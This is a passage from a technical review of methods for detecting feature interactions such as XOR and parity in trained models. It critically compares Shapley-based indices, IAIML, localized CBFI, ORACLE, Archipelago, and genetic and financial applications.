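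The parts can also be misleading for a single input. One example is the additive model (1 − x1 + x2)/2 with its own output as the label. The parts for x1 are (1/8, 1/8, 0) at (0,1) and (0, 0, 1/8) at (0,0). The model has no interactions, but squaring the errors creates one in the loss, so the method finds redundancy at the first input and synergy at the second. Averaging the loss over all inputs before taking the smallest and largest gains solves the problem here and gives (1/8, 0, 0).

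Redundancy in the data need not appear in the model either. If x2 is a copy of x1 and the model reads only x1, the method gives x1 the parts (1/2, 0, 0) and x2 zeros, while interaction information is −1 bit. Both results are correct, because the first describes the model and the second describes the data. This may help to explain why the method did not reliably recover redundancy in an experiment by Aghilar and colleagues. The experiment used eight attributes, including a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one attribute that mattered on its own. The correlation between the estimates and the true roles was 0.98 for the unique parts and 0.85 for the synergistic parts, but only 0.19 for the redundant parts, with a standard deviation of 0.46 across five runs.

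The paper's main result is that, for networks trained on three-attribute parity, the estimated parts are up to 411 times as large as ordinary pair scores. This number is hard to interpret because the paper's theorem gives a pair a Shapley interaction index of ±1/4, which would make the ratio for that index 2, not the reported 411. One possible explanation is that the experiment averaged signed scores over inputs with different labels, so that they cancelled.

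Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They treated ten attention heads (components that move information between words) as attributes, and tested them on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. With only ten heads, they could evaluate all 1,024 sets. Some heads that seemed unimportant on their own had large synergistic parts, such as head 10.0, which slightly worsened the result alone but had a synergistic part of 1.02. The paper describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in two such groups it reports higher average synergy than redundancy (0.27 against 0.17 in one, and 0.20 against 0.04 in the other). When the analysis included 26 heads, redundancy was slightly larger than synergy in both groups, so the balance depends on which heads are included.

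The number of contexts doubles with each attribute, so larger problems require sampling. Aghilar and colleagues could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sets for chest X-rays divided into 196 patches. If the sample misses the least favourable context, the unique part is overestimated. Even a complete search needs precise estimates, because errors add up. Under the paper's bounds, keeping all 1,024 losses for ten attributes within 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 2,100 random draws for each set, and the synergistic part could still be off by 0.2. The result also depends on the background values, so a report of these scores should state them.

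### Searching for pairs that are informative only jointly

Methods for building human-readable classifiers often start by discarding attributes that provide little information about the label on their own. This removes both attributes of an XOR before they are considered together. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, calls two attributes interaction-only if each has almost no mutual information with the label but the pair has a lot. XOR is a perfect example, but AND does not meet the definition.

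The method, IAIML, divides each attribute into four ranges with equal numbers of examples and calculates the interaction information of every pair of attributes. It scores each attribute by its highest-scoring pair and keeps the attributes with the highest scores. One version, IAIML-R, uses these attributes in a search for short rules. The other, IAIML-A, adds the product, sum, difference and absolute difference of each selected pair to a linear classifier. For binary attributes, the absolute difference is XOR.

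Dividing each attribute into four ranges keeps the table of counts for a pair small, at 32 cells with two labels. Krishnamoorthy proves that the ranking is correct with high probability if there are enough examples, but the bound is very loose. For ten attributes and a perfect XOR, it requires about 2.2 million examples for 95% certainty. Far fewer should be enough in practice, because with 100 examples an irrelevant pair scores about 0.06 bits on average by chance, compared with 1 bit for the XOR.

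Krishnamoorthy compared IAIML with boosted trees (XGBoost and LightGBM), RuleFit, which takes its rules from trees, and EBM, an additive model that includes selected pairs of attributes. The table shows the results on five artificial datasets as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with label 1 above a random case with label 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | IAIML-A | IAIML-R | XGBoost | LightGBM | EBM | RuleFit |
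|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs among 100 attributes | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.881 | 0.870 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Three products of two attributes | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| XOR | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Modular arithmetic on a pair | 0.710 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Parity in two groups of three | 0.507 | 0.518 | 0.503 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.508 |

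The first row favors the method over tree-based models, which have difficulty finding two pairs among 100 attributes. It gives less support to the claim that EBM overlooks such pairs. EBM ranks pairs by how much of the error left after the main effects they explain. If there are no main effects, all of the error remains, so an XOR should rank high. EBM did almost as well as IAIML-A.

On the XOR dataset, both versions came last. Krishnamoorthy attributes this to the four operations, none of which turns that dataset's XOR into something a linear classifier can use. Finding a pair of interacting attributes is therefore not enough if the classifier can't represent the interaction. The problem is clearer on the modular arithmetic dataset, which IAIML-R solved almost perfectly by using ranges instead of the four operations.

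Selecting by interaction information helps within IAIML. Across all 40 datasets, replacing it with ordinary information gain lowered the average AUC of a matched version from 0.902 to 0.853. The full IAIML models averaged 0.905 and 0.911, compared with 0.919 for EBM, but they had about 120 components to inspect, compared with EBM's 3,273. On parity, every model performed close to chance. Within a group of three attributes, no pair has any interaction information, so a search limited to pairs cannot detect the interaction.

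## Tests on known interactions and on real data

Nobody knows the true interactions in real data, so researchers usually test detection methods on functions they have written themselves. A model trained on data from such a function may miss one of its interactions or learn one that the function doesn't have, so the right answer can depend on whether the method is meant to find interactions in the function or in the model.

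### Interactions in the data and in the model

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, runs every test twice to separate the explanation method's mistakes from the model's. The first run uses the true function as the model, so any mistake comes from the explanation method. The second run explains a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network trained on 3,000 noisy examples.

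The inputs have eight attributes between 0 and 1. One of the eight functions is additive, and the other seven contain interactions, as in x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4. Oh compares four methods: localized CBFI, short for case-based feature importance, which is the new one; k-SII, a version of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up correctly; interaction values calculated exactly from trees; and the H-statistic. If a function has k interacting pairs, the precision is the share of true pairs among the k highest-ranked ones:

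| Model explained | Localized CBFI | k-SII | Tree interaction values | H-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.95 | – | 0.15 |

The H-statistic ranks the pairs once for the whole model, while the other three methods rank them separately for each input, which is harder. When Oh averaged those three methods' scores over the inputs, they all put the true pairs first for every model. The H-statistic did much worse on XGBoost and the neural network, even though its task was easier. A likely cause is the false alarms described earlier, in which irrelevant pairs get a high H.

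Training can add interactions that the true function lacks. When the methods explained the additive function itself, they all gave every pair a score of exactly zero. For the random forest trained on it, the largest pair score was 4% to 7% of the output's standard deviation, depending on the method. Training can also leave out relationships in the data. When x2 was almost a copy of x1, XGBoost relied mainly on one of them, and localized CBFI called x2 inactive for 72% of inputs, which describes the model correctly but the data poorly.

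### Same interaction value, different behaviour

Oh doesn't claim that localized CBFI detects interactions better than its rivals. Its purpose is to say how an attribute acts in a particular prediction. For each attribute it compares the input with random background cases and calculates three averages:

- The effect alone is the change in output when a background case receives this attribute's value.
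- The effect in context is the change when the attribute gets its actual value and all the others already have theirs.
- The effect of the rest is the change when a background case receives the values of all the other attributes.

The interaction is the effect in context minus the effect alone. An attribute is "standalone" if the two effects are nearly equal, "amplified" if the context strengthens its effect, and "reversed" if the context changes the effect's sign. If the context weakens the effect, the attribute is "redundant" when the other attributes supply at least half of what was lost, and "gated" when they don't. An attribute is "inactive" if it has no appreciable effect, either alone or in context.

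Oh's main example is OR at (1,1) and AND at (1,0). The interaction is −0.25 in both cases, but x1 is superfluous in the first and blocked by x2 in the second. The table adds the results for exclusive-or, calculated from Oh's rules:

| Function and input | x1 alone | x1 in context | Effect of the rest | Interaction | Label of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1,1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | redundant |
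| AND at (1,0) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | gated |
| AND at (1,1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | amplified |
| XOR at (1,1) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | amplified |
| XOR at (1,0), with x2 = 1 in 90% of cases | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | reversed |

XOR's attributes are labelled "amplified" at all four inputs. The label isn't "reversed", as one would expect, because x1 has no effect alone to reverse when the inputs are equally frequent. AND's attributes are also amplified at (1,1), but at other inputs they are sometimes redundant or gated, so one has to look at several inputs to tell XOR and AND apart. The attributes in a parity of three are also amplified everywhere, so the labels don't reveal the order of the interaction either.

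In tests on trained models, Oh's rules identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. A rule that used only k-SII's scores for x1 and for the pair identified none. That comparison is slightly unfair, since always answering "gated" would have got some cases right. Adding up k-SII's scores for all the other attributes also provides the needed information, and Oh's rules then worked about as well with k-SII as with localized CBFI. The labels are therefore the useful part, and the choice of method for computing the scores matters little.

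Localized CBFI can also narrow the search with little computation. It ranks attributes by the average size of each one's interaction with all the others together, then examines pairs among the top 12. In tests with five interacting pairs hidden among up to 200 attributes, the top 12 always contained all ten relevant attributes. The ranking should also work for parity, because if a model has learned parity of any order, each attribute involved scores 1/2 and each irrelevant one scores 0.

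### A grid-based analysis of variance

*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) draws on the factorial experiments of the 1920s. The method divides each attribute's range into a few bins, then fits a network's outputs with a simple model made up of a constant, a table for each attribute and a table for each pair of attributes. It then purifies the tables and uses the typical size of the entries left in a pair's table as the strength of that pair's interaction.

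Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five Shapley-based methods. The scores below measure how well each method ranks the five strongest pairs, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column shows whichever of the five Shapley-based methods scored best, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Data | ORACLE | Best Shapley-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, five attributes of −1 or +1 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
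| Airfoil noise, five attributes | 0.91 (0.69–1.00) | 0.80 (0.59–1.00) |
| kin8nm, eight attributes | 0.99 (0.93–1.00) | 0.94 (0.70–1.00) |
| Image features from a ResNet-18 network | 0.72 (0.56–0.88) | 0.93 (0.78–1.00) |
| Text features from a BERT network | 0.81 (0.62–1.00) | 0.96 (0.80–1.00) |

ORACLE averages higher than the other methods on tabular data and lower on image and text features. Kim and colleagues suggest that bins suit attributes that are meaningful on their own, and that features taken from inside a network mix too many things together. This is plausible, but the intervals overlap in every row, although the paper states that ORACLE's intervals for the airfoil data lie consistently above those of the other methods.

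The comparison also favours ORACLE by design, because the "true" strengths come from an analysis of variance of the network. ORACLE estimates these same quantities, whereas Shapley-based methods estimate something else. If attributes are correlated, this definition of true strength can give a nonzero interaction for an additive network, as it did for x1 + x2 earlier.

Two further results make the airfoil advantage less impressive. A simpler variant, which averages the network's outputs separately for each pair, beat the full method on the same data with a score of 0.99. The score also depended heavily on the number of bins. In a separate test, it was 0.98 with five bins and 0.85 with nine.

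Another measure checks whether a method finds the part of a pair's table where the interaction is strongest. ORACLE scored zero on it with the artificial data. The function there consists of terms like x1·x2, where each attribute is −1 or +1. Such a term has the same absolute value in all four cells, so no part is strongest and the score probably depends on small errors in the fit. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the score to the true interactions being concentrated on a few points.

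Products of this kind are XOR in signed coding, so ORACLE can represent XOR. It can't represent parity of three attributes. All of its tables would be zero, so the fitted model would explain none of the variance in the network's output. The proportion of variance explained is therefore worth reporting.

### Detecting an interaction and attributing the output to it

An interaction score can have the wrong sign for someone who wants to know what a group of words contributed to a prediction. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) starts from this problem, with the example "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each of the four adjectives lowers a sentiment classifier's score, but two of them together lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects. The second difference is therefore positive, and methods based on it give pairs of these adjectives a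 positive score.

Tsang and colleagues concluded that detection and attribution are different tasks, and their system, Archipelago, has a separate tool for each. The attribution tool starts from a neutral baseline, gives only one group of attributes its actual values, and records the change in output. The detection tool squares the second difference for two attributes, once with all other attributes at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline, then averages the two results.

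For exclusive-or at (1,1), with a baseline of zeros, the second difference is −2, but the pair's attribution is 0 because the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline. A reader who saw only the attribution would wrongly conclude that the pair doesn't matter.

The detector would also work for three-attribute parity, because squaring keeps the second differences of +2 and −2 from cancelling. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups, which gives the correct triple. However, three separate pairwise interactions between these attributes would produce the same group.

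Checking only two settings of the other attributes saves a great deal of computation, but it can miss interactions. Suppose x1 and x2 form an XOR only when x3 is 1 and x4 is 0. If the input is (1,1,1,1) and the baseline is all zeros, the two settings checked have x3 and x4 both 1 or both 0, so the XOR is missed. Tsang and colleagues assume that settings mixing input and baseline values are unimportant. That seems reasonable when the baseline means a missing word, but less so when 0 is an ordinary value.

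They tested detection on functions of 40 attributes with values of −1 and +1. One function was a sum of products of two attributes plus main effects. Each of the other three contained at least one AND of 20 attributes. The results are AUC values, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | Products of pairs | Functions with long ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way analysis of variance | 1.00 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, which reads a network's weights | 0.94 | 0.54–0.56 |
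| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.00 | 0.55–0.78 |
| Archipelago | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The products again amount to XORs, and nearly every method found them all. Only Archipelago found the ANDs, supposedly the milder kind of interaction. An AND of 20 attributes is true for about one input in a million, so random sampling will hardly ever find such an input, but the AND is true at one of Archipelago's two settings. Tsang and colleagues chose these functions to suit those settings. Although an XOR is hard to learn from data, it is easy to detect in a model that has already learned it, because it affects the output everywhere.

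The attribution test used a BERT network that classifies film reviews. Archipelago's scores for phrases had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. These figures cover only the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores. They also measure whether an explanation looks sensible to people, which is desirable only if the network itself handles the phrases sensibly.

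### Which tests include exclusive-or

Many benchmarks use products of attributes between 0 and 1, which have very mild interactions. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed, the interaction accounts for only 1/7 of the variance of x1·x2, and main effects account for the rest. In x1·x2·x3, the three-way interaction accounts for 1/37 of the variance. A method that considers only main effects could rank these attributes correctly but would fail completely on XOR.

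Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) use another mild case to test *PredDiff*, which measures how a prediction changes when one or more attributes become unknown. In their test function, the interaction is twice the absolute value of one attribute, xb, times the sign of another. The function also contains 3·xb, so its slope in xb is either 1 or 5 and never changes sign. They compared the result with Shapley interaction scores only by eye. They also warn against trusting intuition about the true interaction in a simple function, because OR, AND and XOR share the same interaction pattern.

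| Test | Interactions | Includes XOR? | XOR attributes without main effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwell and colleagues | sin(π·x1·x2) | no | – |
| Blücher and colleagues | sign of one attribute times size of another | no | – |
| Kim and colleagues, artificial data | products of −1 and +1 | yes | not guaranteed |
| Tsang and colleagues, 40 attributes | products of −1 and +1, long ANDs | yes | no |
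| Oh | mostly products, one XOR | yes | yes |
| Donick and Lera, described next | one XOR with noisy labels | yes | yes |

None of these tests contains parity of three or more attributes. Krishnamoorthy's did, and every model there did little better than chance.

Oh's benchmark includes a proper XOR, but the published precision is an average over seven functions, with no separate figure for XOR. A method that always missed the XOR and was otherwise perfect would still score 0.86, the same as localized CBFI on the neural network. k-SII averaged 0.94 or more, so it must have found the XOR for at least 60% of inputs. Localized CBFI probably did well on XOR too, because Oh attributes most of its errors to other functions.

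Donick and Lera (2020), in *Uncovering Feature Interdependencies in High-Noise Environments with Stepwise Lookahead Decision Forests*, generated 2,000 cases with two attributes that form an XOR and six irrelevant ones, then added noise by flipping a growing share of the labels. Their lookahead forest chooses three splits at a time. With little noise, it was hardly better than an ordinary forest or XGBoost, and only a single greedy tree fell behind. It was clearly better under heavy noise, when every method was close to guessing. An XOR with little noise and few attributes is too easy a test for an ensemble, because some of its greedy trees will split on the right attributes by luck.

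### Gene pairs without separate effects

Genetics is the field that has searched hardest for XOR-like patterns in real data. Geneticists call interactions between genes epistasis. Multifactor dimensionality reduction (MDR), which Marylyn Ritchie and colleagues introduced in a 2001 study of breast cancer, looks for combinations of genetic variants that affect the risk of a disease even if no single variant does. For each pair of variants, it works as follows:

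1. Count the people with and without the disease for every combination of the two variants.
2. Mark a combination as high-risk if the ratio of these counts is above a threshold, such as 1.
3. Replace the two variants with one new attribute, which is 1 for high-risk combinations and 0 for the others.
4. Check how well this attribute predicts the disease in people who were not used in the first two steps.

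For XOR, the combinations 01 and 10 are high-risk, so the new attribute equals the label. The same procedure works for triples and larger sets, including parity, as long as the search covers sets of that size. But a good score doesn't prove an interaction. If only x1 matters, the pair x1 and x2 predicts just as well, so one also has to compare the result with an additive model.

The 2001 study is evidence for such patterns because it reported an interaction among four variants, none of which had a significant effect of its own. Researchers have since applied MDR to many other conditions, including high blood pressure, autism and tuberculosis.

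The main reason to doubt these patterns is that chance easily produces them. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, so four variants have 81 combinations, and a study of 400 people has about five people per combination. Even if the disease occurred at random, labelling each group of five by its majority would be right for 69% of people. That is why the fourth step uses other people, and why researchers also repeat the search on shuffled labels. The number of candidates adds to the problem, because 500,000 variants form 125 billion pairs, and about six billion would pass a 5% significance test by chance. Filtering out variants that have no effect of their own would make the search manageable, but would also discard every perfect XOR.

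There is also reason to expect few pure interactions, because XOR has no main effects only if its attributes are balanced, and many variants are rare. Suppose two independent variants are each carried by 10% of people, and people get a disease if they carry exactly one of them. This is a perfect XOR, but main effects account for 78% of its variance, so studying one variant at a time would find both. For the main effects to vanish, the risk for people with both variants would have to differ from the average by exactly nine times as much as the risk for people with only one, and in the opposite direction. No biological process seems likely to maintain this balance, and it would disappear in a population where the variants had other frequencies.

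Hill, Goddard and Visscher made a similar argument in 2008, finding that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often nearly all of it, even if the genes interact. So there is fairly strong evidence against pairs of genes in which neither has an effect on its own, but not against gene interactions in general.

Biology has at least one clear example of XOR-like logic. Donick and Lera mention the fruit fly gene *Sxl*, which must be active for a female to survive and inactive for a male. But a dataset of living flies wouldn't show this as an interaction, because every fly in it has survived and the survival label never varies. The pattern would appear only as a perfect correlation between sex and gene activity.

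### Markets and medical bills

Donick and Lera also looked for XOR in financial data. They used eight indicators based on past prices and trading volumes to predict whether the prices of 16 commodities would rise or fall the next day. They trained the models on data from 2012 to 2017 and tested them on data from 2018 to 2020. According to the paper, the lookahead forest did significantly better than always guessing the more common direction for five of the commodities, and the ordinary forest did so for three.

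The p-values from those significance tests look too low. For copper, the lookahead forest was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the constant guess, and the reported p-value is 0.039. But three years have only about 750 trading days, and a sample of that size would give a p-value of about 0.24.

Copper is also the paper's example of an XOR in real data. A high value of RSI, an indicator that suggests many people have been buying, predicts a fall in price when trading volume is high and a rise when volume is low. In a simulated trading strategy using only these two attributes, the lookahead forest had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.46, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary forest. The simulation ignored trading costs.

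Donick and Lera's evidence is weak because they picked the most XOR-like of five frequent combinations, and the pattern they show comes from the forest's predictions, so it may exist in the model but not in the market. In their test on data from 2018 to 2020, a single greedy tree predicted copper with 54.8% accuracy, better than the lookahead forest. They acknowledge that XOR-like patterns may be rare in practice, which would explain why lookahead has so often failed to help.

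Interactions are easier to find when one of the attributes also has a clear main effect. Oh trained a random forest to predict medical insurance charges and found that the effect of smoking depends on body-mass index. Judging by the average effects, smoking raises the predicted charge by roughly $26,000 for people with an index of 30 or more and by roughly $10,000 for others. This interaction is large, and any greedy tree can find it because smoking has a clear main effect, raising the charge in both groups.

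Across six other datasets and six types of model, Oh estimated that interactions make up 42% to 79% of the explained effect. By the same measure, AND scores 50% and XOR 100%, so these models are far from additive. But the figures don't measure how often an effect changes direction. The figures for the three classification datasets also depend on the scale, because Oh explained probabilities rather than log-odds.
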